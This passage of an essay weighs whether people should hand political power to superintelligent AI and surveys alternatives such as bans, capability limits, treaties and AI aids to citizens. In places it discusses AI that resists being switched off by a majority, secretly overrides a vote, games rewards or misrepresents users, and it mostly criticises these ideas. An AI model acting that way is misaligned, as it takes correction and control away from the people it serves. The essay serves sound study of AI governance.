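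Amodei answered the same day in a post on X, which NDTV Profit reprinted. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed since ancient Greece that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks that even if it were true, a society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He added that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

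He also accused Axios of confusing government by AI with the automation of particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thought automation could save many lives, but he wanted limits on AI that builds its own successors, and thought governments or companies might have to slow some uses of AI to protect jobs. People might also prefer to keep doing some things themselves even if a machine did them better.

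### Charges on both sides

Anthropic's critics say that giving up some decisions leads people towards giving up their freedom. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, Altman had said earlier in the month that curing cancer in exchange for all agency and control was "a terrible sales pitch". Amodei accused some rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, meaning that they repeated slogans about human control but sold much the same products as Anthropic. He has a point, since all the leading companies compete to sell systems that can do more work with less supervision. But that includes Anthropic. The Straits Times notes that the company said in its stock market filing that each Claude model speeds up the development of the next, and that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September.

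Axios stood by its story in a follow-up, which appears in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). Outsiders disagreed about whether to believe the denial. Zvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, found it consistent with everything he knew Amodei had said. He dated the slide to 2023 and doubted that it had gone through full corporate approval. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. The slide and the unnamed sources are fair evidence that some people at Anthropic have favored a handover, but they are poor evidence of what Amodei believes and don't establish that the company plans one.

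Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a democratic process would begin by asking people whether they wanted anyone to build such machines at all. This criticism would hold even if Amodei were sincere. The article also quotes a February interview in which Amodei said that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, but that he wouldn't do this yet because legislatures are so slow. This fits badly with his November post, which did not treat slowness as an argument against democracy. Amodei could reply that a company's rules for its chatbot are not a government. That is true of Claude today, but it would be less true of a system everyone depended on.

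Amodei's argument against autocracy is good because, like Lazar's, it would still apply if the machine made no mistakes. But autocrats usually take power without people's consent, so the argument is less decisive against letting a machine govern after a free vote. Some supporters of a handover have something like that in mind.

### The case for a handover

The blogger Scott Alexander, who is widely read among people who work on AI, makes the fullest case for handing over power in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*. He calls the idea plausible, arguing from the liberal view that the state exists to help individuals achieve their own goals by keeping order, redistributing money and helping people coordinate. People would let robots collect the rubbish if they did it more safely than human dustmen, and Alexander sees no reason to treat legislators differently. He suspects that those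 who do are thinking like nationalists, who want one of their own kind in charge so that they can feel they are on top.

The comparison leaves out the council's power to sack dustmen. A president is a public servant only because the public can dismiss him. The charge of nationalism also seems misplaced. Indians who wanted the British to leave did care who was in charge, but they also wanted to be able to change the laws.

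Alexander's other argument is better. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he thinks democracy survives partly because rulers need workers and soldiers. Once machines do the work and the fighting, whoever commands them could seize power and perhaps keep it for ever, so a free society would have to stop every attempt at a coup. Spreading AI around the economy wouldn't help, because an army has to take orders from somebody. If Alexander is right, the realistic alternative to trusting a machine may be trusting a handful of people with an army that never disobeys.

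He discusses five forms of handover, from weakest to strongest. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists what appear to be the same five: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The first name recalls the Turkish army, which considered itself the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic. A machine in that position could leave politics to people and refuse to take part in a coup. The precedent is partly discouraging, because the Turkish army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 in the name of protecting the republic.

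In the last form, people convinced that a godlike AI was fully aligned with human interests would ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) takes this to be the version Alexander prefers, and asks how anyone could be sure the machine was benevolent. Teslo also can't see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. The danger of a coup is no reason to choose this version, because a machine that only refused to help tyrants would deal with that danger.

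Zvi opposes handovers, but he thinks their other opponents have no better alternative to offer than not building superintelligence at all. He writes that most AI companies know people don't want a handover, and that they talk vaguely about democracy in the hope that somebody will work out the details later. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman has proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people.

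### Replacing humanity

Alexander complains that critics confuse people like him with "successionists", who think AI should replace humanity as the ruler of the Earth even at the cost of human lives or interests. Supporters of a handover, by contrast, want it because they think people would benefit.

Teslo's example is Ginevra Lily Davis's essay *The Silicon Man*, which describes human beings as a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. On this view, people may have fulfilled their purpose once they have made something greater. Supporters usually argue that what matters in the universe is intelligence, experience, or the creation of beautiful and interesting things, and that machines could have far more of these than we do and could carry them to other stars. They consider preferring humans merely because we are human a prejudice, like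 preferring one's own race. They also argue that parents hope their children will surpass them, and that people should feel the same about their machines.

Evolution made us able to build computers, but that doesn't mean building our successors is our purpose, since evolution also made us able to commit murder. The comparison with parents doesn't justify replacing people either. Parents may be delighted to have a daughter cleverer than they are, but this doesn't entitle her to kill them and take their house. Even if machines had a higher moral status than people, that would be a reason to treat them well, and perhaps to share the universe with them, but it would not oblige eight billion people to make way for them. The machines might also feel nothing, in which case the successionists would have replaced humanity with something that has no experiences at all.

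Ball defends human primacy differently. He argues that people built civilisation, so any AI systems that join the conversation must recognise it as a human one. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* reports that Ball calls this attitude "human chauvinism", and objects that he gives no account of virtue or value to support it. The objection is fair, because being here first is a weak reason for people to be in charge. But people don't have to be superior to everything else to have a right to exist and manage their own affairs.

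### May a free people give up its freedom?

If a people understood what a handover involved and voted for it anyway, it might seem undemocratic to stop them. Thomas Hobbes would have had no objection to the handover. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that life without a ruler would be a war of everyone against everyone, and that people could escape it by agreeing with one another to give up the right to govern themselves and to regard whatever the ruler does as their own act. The ruler promises nothing, so he can't break the agreement, and the subjects can't replace him without his permission. They keep little beyond the right to resist someone who comes to kill them, though they owe obedience only as long as the ruler can protect them.

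A benevolent superintelligence looks like an ideal ruler on these terms, since it would protect people better than any king. But Hobbes thought an agreement was necessary because people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or with help. If anyone had irresistible power, he wrote, that power alone would give him the right to rule, as it does God. By that reasoning, a superintelligence that nobody could resist would have the right to rule without our consent. Few people now accept that power gives a right to rule. John Locke also mocked the idea of agreeing to an absolute ruler, saying it supposed that people would guard against polecats and foxes but think it safe to let lions devour them.

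John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the best-known argument against giving up one's freedom. Mill thought society should normally let adults make their own choices, even bad ones. Yet he held that a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery should be void, because the principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free". He reasoned that we leave people alone because we value their liberty, and a man who sells himself gives up all future use of it.

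Mill's argument against letting people sell themselves into slavery doesn't rule out every choice that is hard to reverse. People have children, give away kidneys and emigrate, and still direct most of their lives afterward. People under a permanent machine government might keep much of their private freedom, which would leave them better off than slaves. But they could never again vote on anything important. Mill's reasoning seems to apply to the vote that hands over power, because the reasons to respect that vote are also reasons to keep holding votes.

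Mill accepted despotism over peoples he called barbarians, provided it aimed at their improvement. A supporter of a handover could cite this, since a superintelligence might think all of us backward. The idea was among Mill's worst, and it helped to excuse the British Empire, for which he worked. But he also thought such rule lost its justification once people could improve through free discussion, and people who can debate a handover have already reached that point.

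A vote is also worse than the slave's contract in one respect, because the man who sells himself gives up only his own freedom. If seven million of a country's ten million adults voted for permanent rule by machine, they would give away the freedom of the three million who voted against it. Minorities normally accept defeat because they may win the next vote, and permanent rule would end that chance.

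People not yet born would have no vote on whether to hand over power. Thomas Paine wrote in 1791 that governing beyond the grave was "the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies", because each generation has as much right to decide for itself as the one before. All laws bind people who had no part in making them, but later generations can usually repeal them. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment abolishing the principle that all state authority comes from the people, so the German parliament could not lawfully vote for permanent rule by machine.

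The unborn have other interests too. If Alexander is right that the alternative might be a permanent human dictatorship, they might well prefer to be ruled by AI. They might also prefer AI rule if refusing it meant dying of diseases the AI could have cured. These possibilities could justify a generation in taking a risk on its descendants' behalf, but they give it much less reason to make the decision irreversible.

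### A bank, a court and a government

A parliament might let a superintelligence set interest rates, with instructions to keep inflation near 2%. By Amodei's distinction this might count as automating a task, but it is also governing. If rates rise by one percentage point, a family with a £200,000 mortgage may pay another £2,000 a year, while people with savings gain. But unelected central bankers already make such decisions, and in this case a simple majority in parliament could still change the target or give the job back to a human committee.

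The right to dismiss the machine could become expensive to use. If lenders trusted the machine more than any committee, they might charge the government more to borrow as soon as ministers talked of dismissing it. The country would also need to keep some economists in practice so that they could take over at short notice. With those precautions, the arrangement looks like hiring an expert, and Mill would not have objected to it.

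Suppose two countries quarrel over a river and agree to let an AI court divide the water between them. Its rulings are final, but either country may leave the agreement after giving two years' notice. The rulings have to be binding to be useful, since neither country would give up water in return for a promise the other could break. Leaving wouldn't undo the effects of earlier rulings, so a farmer whose crops failed in the third year because of a ruling wouldn't get them back if his country left in the sixth.

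The clause about leaving is the weak point. If the countries dispute whether a notice to leave is valid and the court decides, the court is judging the limits of its own power. It might rule, perhaps correctly, that leaving would violate the rights of villagers downstream. The countries would be wise to decide for themselves whether a notice is valid. As long as they do, and keep their own officials and police, each has bound itself for a time without giving up its self-government.

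In the third case, a country votes to let a superintelligence make its laws and command its police and army. The constitution requires a vote every ten years on whether to keep the arrangement. Legally, this is as easy to revoke as the central bank's powers, but the superintelligence now controls the police and army, which would have to enforce a vote to end it. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws for four years, and in 1937 a parliament with no opposition renewed it.

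If people voted to hand power to a superintelligent AI, that could easily be their last free vote, whatever the constitution said. A benevolent machine would be nothing like Hitler, and it might step down willingly if it lost a later vote. But the people would be depending on its goodwill, much as Nora depended on Torvald's in *A Doll's House*. After forty years, there might also be few people left who knew how to run a ministry.

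Whether people can take a power back therefore seems more important than whether it counts as governing or as a task. The machine that only guards against coups is hard to judge by this test. Its power is narrow, but it would be useless if a president could switch it off. If the people had a way to remove it, a tyrant could frighten or deceive them into using it. Making the machine harder to remove would protect the country better against tyrants, but would also make a mistake in the machine harder to correct.

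### What would the public accept?

Public support for giving AI political power depends a great deal on how researchers word the question. In 2019 IE University in Madrid asked about 2,500 adults in eight European countries whether they would let an AI make important decisions about running their country, and a quarter were in favour. In 2021 it asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Among the Europeans, 51% were in favour, but support varied by country, with 66% of Spaniards in favour and 69% of people in Britain against. Outside Europe, 60% of Americans were against and 75% of Chinese respondents were in favour.

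The two surveys covered different countries, so they don't show that opinion changed. The second question also involved having fewer politicians, which many people would welcome no matter who got the seats. Both surveys came before ChatGPT, when most people had never talked to a capable AI system. Neither covered giving up power permanently. An AI with some of the seats in a parliament could still lose a vote, and the human members could pass a law to remove it.

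Support may be higher among the people closest to the technology. Williams cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community favours a handover, and says the idea is extremely unpopular with the general public. The estimate is one writer's impression, and Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when the essay appeared. Some politicians seem to expect voters to be hostile. Mills reports that Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible 2028 presidential candidate, cited Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, not to robots.

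## What arrangements might keep people in charge of their common life?

People who oppose handing control to superhuman machines still need a plan for living with them or without them. Proposals range from an outright ban to a kind of partnership, and they protect different things.

### A ban with two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about dangerous technologies, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could do it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported it. The signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon and included Steve Wozniak, who had once talked about people becoming pets of machines.

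A ban keeps the most options open, because people who haven't built a superintelligence can still decide to build one. Zvi expects strong forces to push people towards a handover once such a machine exists, which is a reason to decide beforehand. The two conditions also cover more than safety, because a machine that people could control would not dominate them in Sparrow's sense, and requiring public support gives the public a say in the decision. But the statement doesn't settle whose support would count. If most Americans were in favour and most Indians against, an American company that went ahead would expose Indians to a risk most of them had rejected.

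During a ban, people would lose whatever good the machine would have done, including any lives it would have saved. A ban could also fail if regulators didn't recognise a forbidden project in time. Lawmakers have often relied on the number of calculations used to train a model, and California's 2025 law on the most advanced models applies above 10²⁶. Yet most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 needed fewer than that, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. As training methods improved, regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold and would end up policing more ordinary research.

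### A limit on the gap

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. They argued that even a perfectly aligned machine might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough, starting with people's ability to monitor what the model was doing.

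This proposal addresses the gap in ability that, in Rost's view, makes the usual checks on power fail. If people can't govern a machine they can't evaluate, they can stop before they build one.

They would then need to measure the gap. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a yardstick eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads a text and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, its log-perplexity over *N* tokens is:

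*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

A lower score means better predictions. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, so it typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, or about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

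Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data and published his own company's figures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) doubted that this measure could serve as a limit by itself. The measure covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Developers later use reinforcement learning to reward the model for solving problems, which can make it much more capable without changing its score. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had almost the same pretraining score but reached 127 and 149 on an index of general capability.

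A limit on log-perplexity could stop the wrong model. IT之家 gives o3's log-perplexity as 0.902, while GPT-4.5 had a lower, and so better, figure of 0.876 but reached only 137 on the index. If the industry had set the limit at 0.89, it would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that companies would find ways to game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. He would combine several safeguards, including tests of finished models, outside auditors inside the companies, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next.

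The two scientists disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki had admitted that his measure misses advances outside pretraining, and had proposed using it alongside other measures. But it misses a striking amount. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

Using perplexity to limit how far AI may exceed people has a more basic problem. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people are worse than even quite small language models at predicting the next token. By that standard machines overtook us years ago, when they could barely write a sensible essay. Requiring that people be able to monitor a model is closer to what matters for self-government, because it depends on what human overseers can follow.

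It is also unclear who would apply the limits. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki's plan doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Altman wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). But he and Brockman proposed no procedure for making that decision. If the companies set the limits, people would be safer from machines but would depend on the companies as much as before.

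Companies sometimes hold back voluntarily. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September, and Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). However, these delays last only weeks, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, thinks only a law would make everyone comply.

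Rivalry with China could also defeat a law. Amodei has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks this is because fear of losing a race shapes the debate more than measurements do. If so, an American government might agree to limits in principle but always decide it was too early to apply them.

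### The Manchester Compact

On the day Altman and Brockman published their proposal, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham plans to use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

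Governments could sign such a compact without giving up much, which makes it easier to achieve than a ban but also easier to ignore. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no system of inspections, and then secretly built the largest germ warfare programme in history. The compact's promises about disclosure and independent checks may therefore matter more than its central principle. Inspectors can find out whether a company reported an accident, but they would find it much harder to establish that a minister who approves everything a machine recommends is no longer in control.

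Human control is also different from self-government. The G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia, whose rulers could keep all AI systems under human control without giving citizens any say in their use. An agreement that included these countries might still be worth having, since a machine that escaped control in one country could harm all the others. But it would do more to keep humanity independent of machines than to protect anyone's right to vote.

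### AI on the citizens' side

Bans, limits and treaties restrain machines but don't make people better at governing themselves. *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay by the political economist Andrew Hall, describes how AI might help them improve. Hall uses "political superintelligence" to mean tools that help citizens and institutions understand politics and act effectively, not a machine that solves politics for them. He divides the work into three layers: information, representation and governance.

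Better information can improve government even without AI. Hall cites research by Snyder and Strömberg, who found that where American newspapers covered politicians more closely, voters knew more about them, voted less by party and got harder-working representatives. AI advisers could do much more, but they can also mislead. Hall and his colleagues found that AI models recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters in Japan, apparently because the models had access to plenty of material on the party's website but very little from established newspapers.

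The representation layer would give every citizen an AI delegate. It could watch council meetings, flag decisions that affected her, claim benefits she was due and perhaps suggest how to vote. Hall's experiments show why this is risky. Agents that he and his colleagues gave repetitive, grinding work more often adopted the persona of an aggrieved Marxist, and a delegate that did so might misrepresent a Conservative citizen. Others changed their advice on shareholder votes after small changes in the wording of a proposal. The company behind the model can also alter a delegate at any time, so a citizen couldn't be sure that hers would file a complaint against that company if she told it to.

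Hall observes that when an AI company publishes a "constitution" for its models, it writes, interprets and enforces the document itself, and can rewrite it at any time. He would like companies, governments, researchers and civil society to negotiate binding rules, as delegates to a constitutional convention do. A company might also promise to give outside reviewers the power to halt its work, provided its rivals promise the same.

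This plan gives up fewer of AI's benefits than a ban or a limit would, and it is the only one that tries to make citizens more capable. But its first two layers depend on the third, which Hall considers the hardest and most speculative. A delegate can also do too much. If it forms a woman's opinion and casts her vote, as well as telling her what the council is planning, her own views have little influence.

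People may need such tools just to keep the influence they have. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Consent would then mean very little, so they suggest it might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser or if an "AI guardian" had approved the deal. This could work if rival AI systems were independent of one another, but a guardian that could veto a person's decisions would itself need oversight.

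### Summaries of the public will

In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment with a system named the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public discussion. British participants in small groups each wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted several statements that the whole group might endorse. Another model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predictions to pick a winner. The members then criticised the winning draft, and the machine used their criticisms to write a revised statement.

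More than 5,700 people took part in the research. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points after the exercise. Results were similar in an online citizens' assembly whose members resembled the British population.

The result is impressive, but the margin over the mediators was modest, and the mediators were ordinary participants with no professional training. The members communicated only through the machine, which may have kept tempers down but also meant that nobody had to face the person she disagreed with. Agreement isn't always a good sign, since a group can converge on a bland or mistaken statement.

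Real communities have since tried related tools. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 residents in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used an online platform to propose about 4,000 ideas for the area's future and cast more than a million votes on them. AI tools from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, helped to summarise the results. More than half of the ideas were supported by at least 80% of those who voted on them. The participants volunteered, so they may not have been typical of the area's residents. Agreeing that a town needs better pavements is also easier than agreeing on who should pay for them.

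In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue that such summaries can help people discover common ground but should never bind them. In their view, there is no pre-existing public will that a good enough method could detect. A poll of people's first reactions, a poll after a weekend of discussion and an AI summary of their essays may give three different answers, and each depends on choices made by whoever designed the method. A government that treated one of these answers as a command would be presenting the designer's choices as the people's will. They compare a good summary to a compass, which helps travellers find their way without prescribing a route.

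Elections also depend on design, and their results do bind people. Britain's voting system can give a party a large majority of seats with barely a third of the votes. But people know the rules of an election, cast the votes themselves and can remove the winners a few years later. The Habermas Machine chose between drafts by predicting how group members would vote. Isaac Asimov described an extreme version of this in his 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a computer interviews one voter and works out the rest of the election from the answers. Even if the computer predicted every vote correctly, the other voters would have had no part in the decision.

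### Symbiosis

The philosopher Simon Friederich argues that a very capable system that always tried to do what its operators wanted would give them enormous power, which somebody would sooner or later abuse. This danger would last as long as the system existed, whereas a misaligned machine is mainly a danger until engineers learn how to build a safe one.

Friederich suggests that liberal democracies might build artificial general intelligence that answers to no particular person. It would respect human rights, help to meet people's needs and resist anyone who tried to take it over. His models are institutions such as constitutional courts and universities, whose academic freedom helps them resist politicians who want convenient findings. The machine would probably have some preferences of its own. It might, for example, want people not to crowd into big cities, and they would go along with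 this to maintain the partnership. Friederich calls the arrangement symbiosis.

Symbiosis would protect people from a dictator with an obedient army of machines, which Scott Alexander also greatly fears. But it would do so by putting the machine beyond anyone's command, even a majority's. Judges, by contrast, are human and retire, and a people can amend the constitution that judges interpret. If 70% of voters wanted to switch the machine off, it would have to decide whether this was a democratic decision or an attempted takeover. Friederich says that people would accept the machine's preferences freely, but that would be true only if they could refuse, and he doesn't explain how they could.

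Foreign relations would be difficult too. If the democracies shared their machine with dictatorships, they could hardly design it to require respect for civil rights, but dictatorships that were left out would build their own. Friederich hopes that rapid economic growth would tempt other countries to join and to become more democratic in return. He presents all this tentatively, and has since come to think that a good outcome may require radically slowing the development of such machines.

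### Domains and enclosures

A simpler arrangement would let machines run medicine and logistics but reserve politics, moral choices, relationships and creative work for people. *The Solved World*, an essay on benevolent superintelligence, objects to this division. Its author welcomes relief from disease and poverty, but thinks people direct their own lives only if their choices can really fail. The essay calls the reserved areas "enclosures", however large and comfortable, if a superior mind has decided which choices to leave to us and how hard they should be.

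One reply is that constitutions also reserve domains. The American one forbids Congress to establish a national church, and this isn't seen as confining Baptists. Whether a boundary confines people depends on who drew it and who can move it. Americans' own representatives drew this one, and three-quarters of the states would have to agree to remove it.

Other boundaries have lasted only as long as the stronger party respected them. In 1867 the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache signed a treaty with the United States that reserved land for them and required the consent of three-quarters of their adult men before any of it could be given up. Congress later opened the land to settlers without that consent, and in 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had the power to do so.

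The objection therefore holds for a domain that a superintelligence grants people, but not for one that they keep for themselves and can defend. The essay also argues that people who restricted the machine would have to know better than it does what makes human beings flourish. That seems wrong, since a couple can keep a brilliant brother-in-law out of their finances without knowing more about money than he does.

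A reserved domain has to include the freedom to make mistakes, even painful ones. Suppose a town votes for a cheap flood wall, and the machine correctly predicts that it will break. If the machine secretly strengthens the wall, the vote meant very little. If it does nothing, people may drown, including children who had no vote. It could instead warn the town and then rescue people when the water came, which would leave the town the decision and some of its consequences. Fire brigades already rescue people who smoke in bed without controlling how they live.

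### Which values favour which arrangement?

Bostrom and colleagues offer a way to compare such arrangements without first settling which values are right. They call it a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point. For each political starting point, they ask in which direction the arrival of superintelligence should move a person's views. Someone who cares only a little about foreign aid today, for instance, should want an extremely rich country to give at least a little, because even 0.1% of its income could transform the lives of the world's poor.

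One of their aims is progress fast enough to benefit people now alive. A seventy-year-old with a failing heart might accept OpenAI's limits but dread a thirty-year ban. Another aim is that everyone exposed to the risk should share in the benefits, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. Someone who starts from fairness therefore has reason to prefer an agreement between governments to one between companies. But a share of the profits would only compensate the girl, and someone who starts from self-government would also want her to have a say.

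People who dislike gambling with power should want to spread it widely. As Bostrom and colleagues observe, most of us would rather be sure of running our own life than have a 10% chance of ruling ten people and a 90% chance of ruling nobody, not even ourselves. This preference favours Hall's delegates and reserved domains. In a very rich world, reserved domains might also take only a tiny fraction of total resources, so even people who found it silly for a region to want human teachers, judges and councillors would have little reason to refuse.

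Someone who mainly fears catastrophe may instead favor central control. Bostrom and colleagues think that if a new technology made it easy to destroy humanity, preventing disaster could require worldwide surveillance or a single global authority. Such a person might then prefer Friederich's incorruptible machine to a patchwork of self-governing towns, which would look dangerous.

The arrangements a person favours may depend most on why she values taking part in politics. Votes and arguments inform governments and make them consider different interests. A superintelligence might learn what people need and weigh their interests without asking anyone, and Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it might come to seem "quaint and perverse" to insist on taking part if this only made decisions worse. People who value elections only for their results would then have little reason to keep AI summaries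 of the public will from becoming binding, while those who value governing themselves alongside their neighbours would want limits on the machines that people could still enforce.

Bostrom and colleagues also want governments to be able either to act fast during such a transition or to slow it down. Hall's convention and Burnham's compact would probably take years to negotiate, so both may need a ban or a limit to give them time. People can lift a ban or raise a limit later, but they might never be able to leave a symbiosis. That is a good reason for undecided people to start with a ban or a limit, though it will seem less compelling to those who expect to die before it ends.
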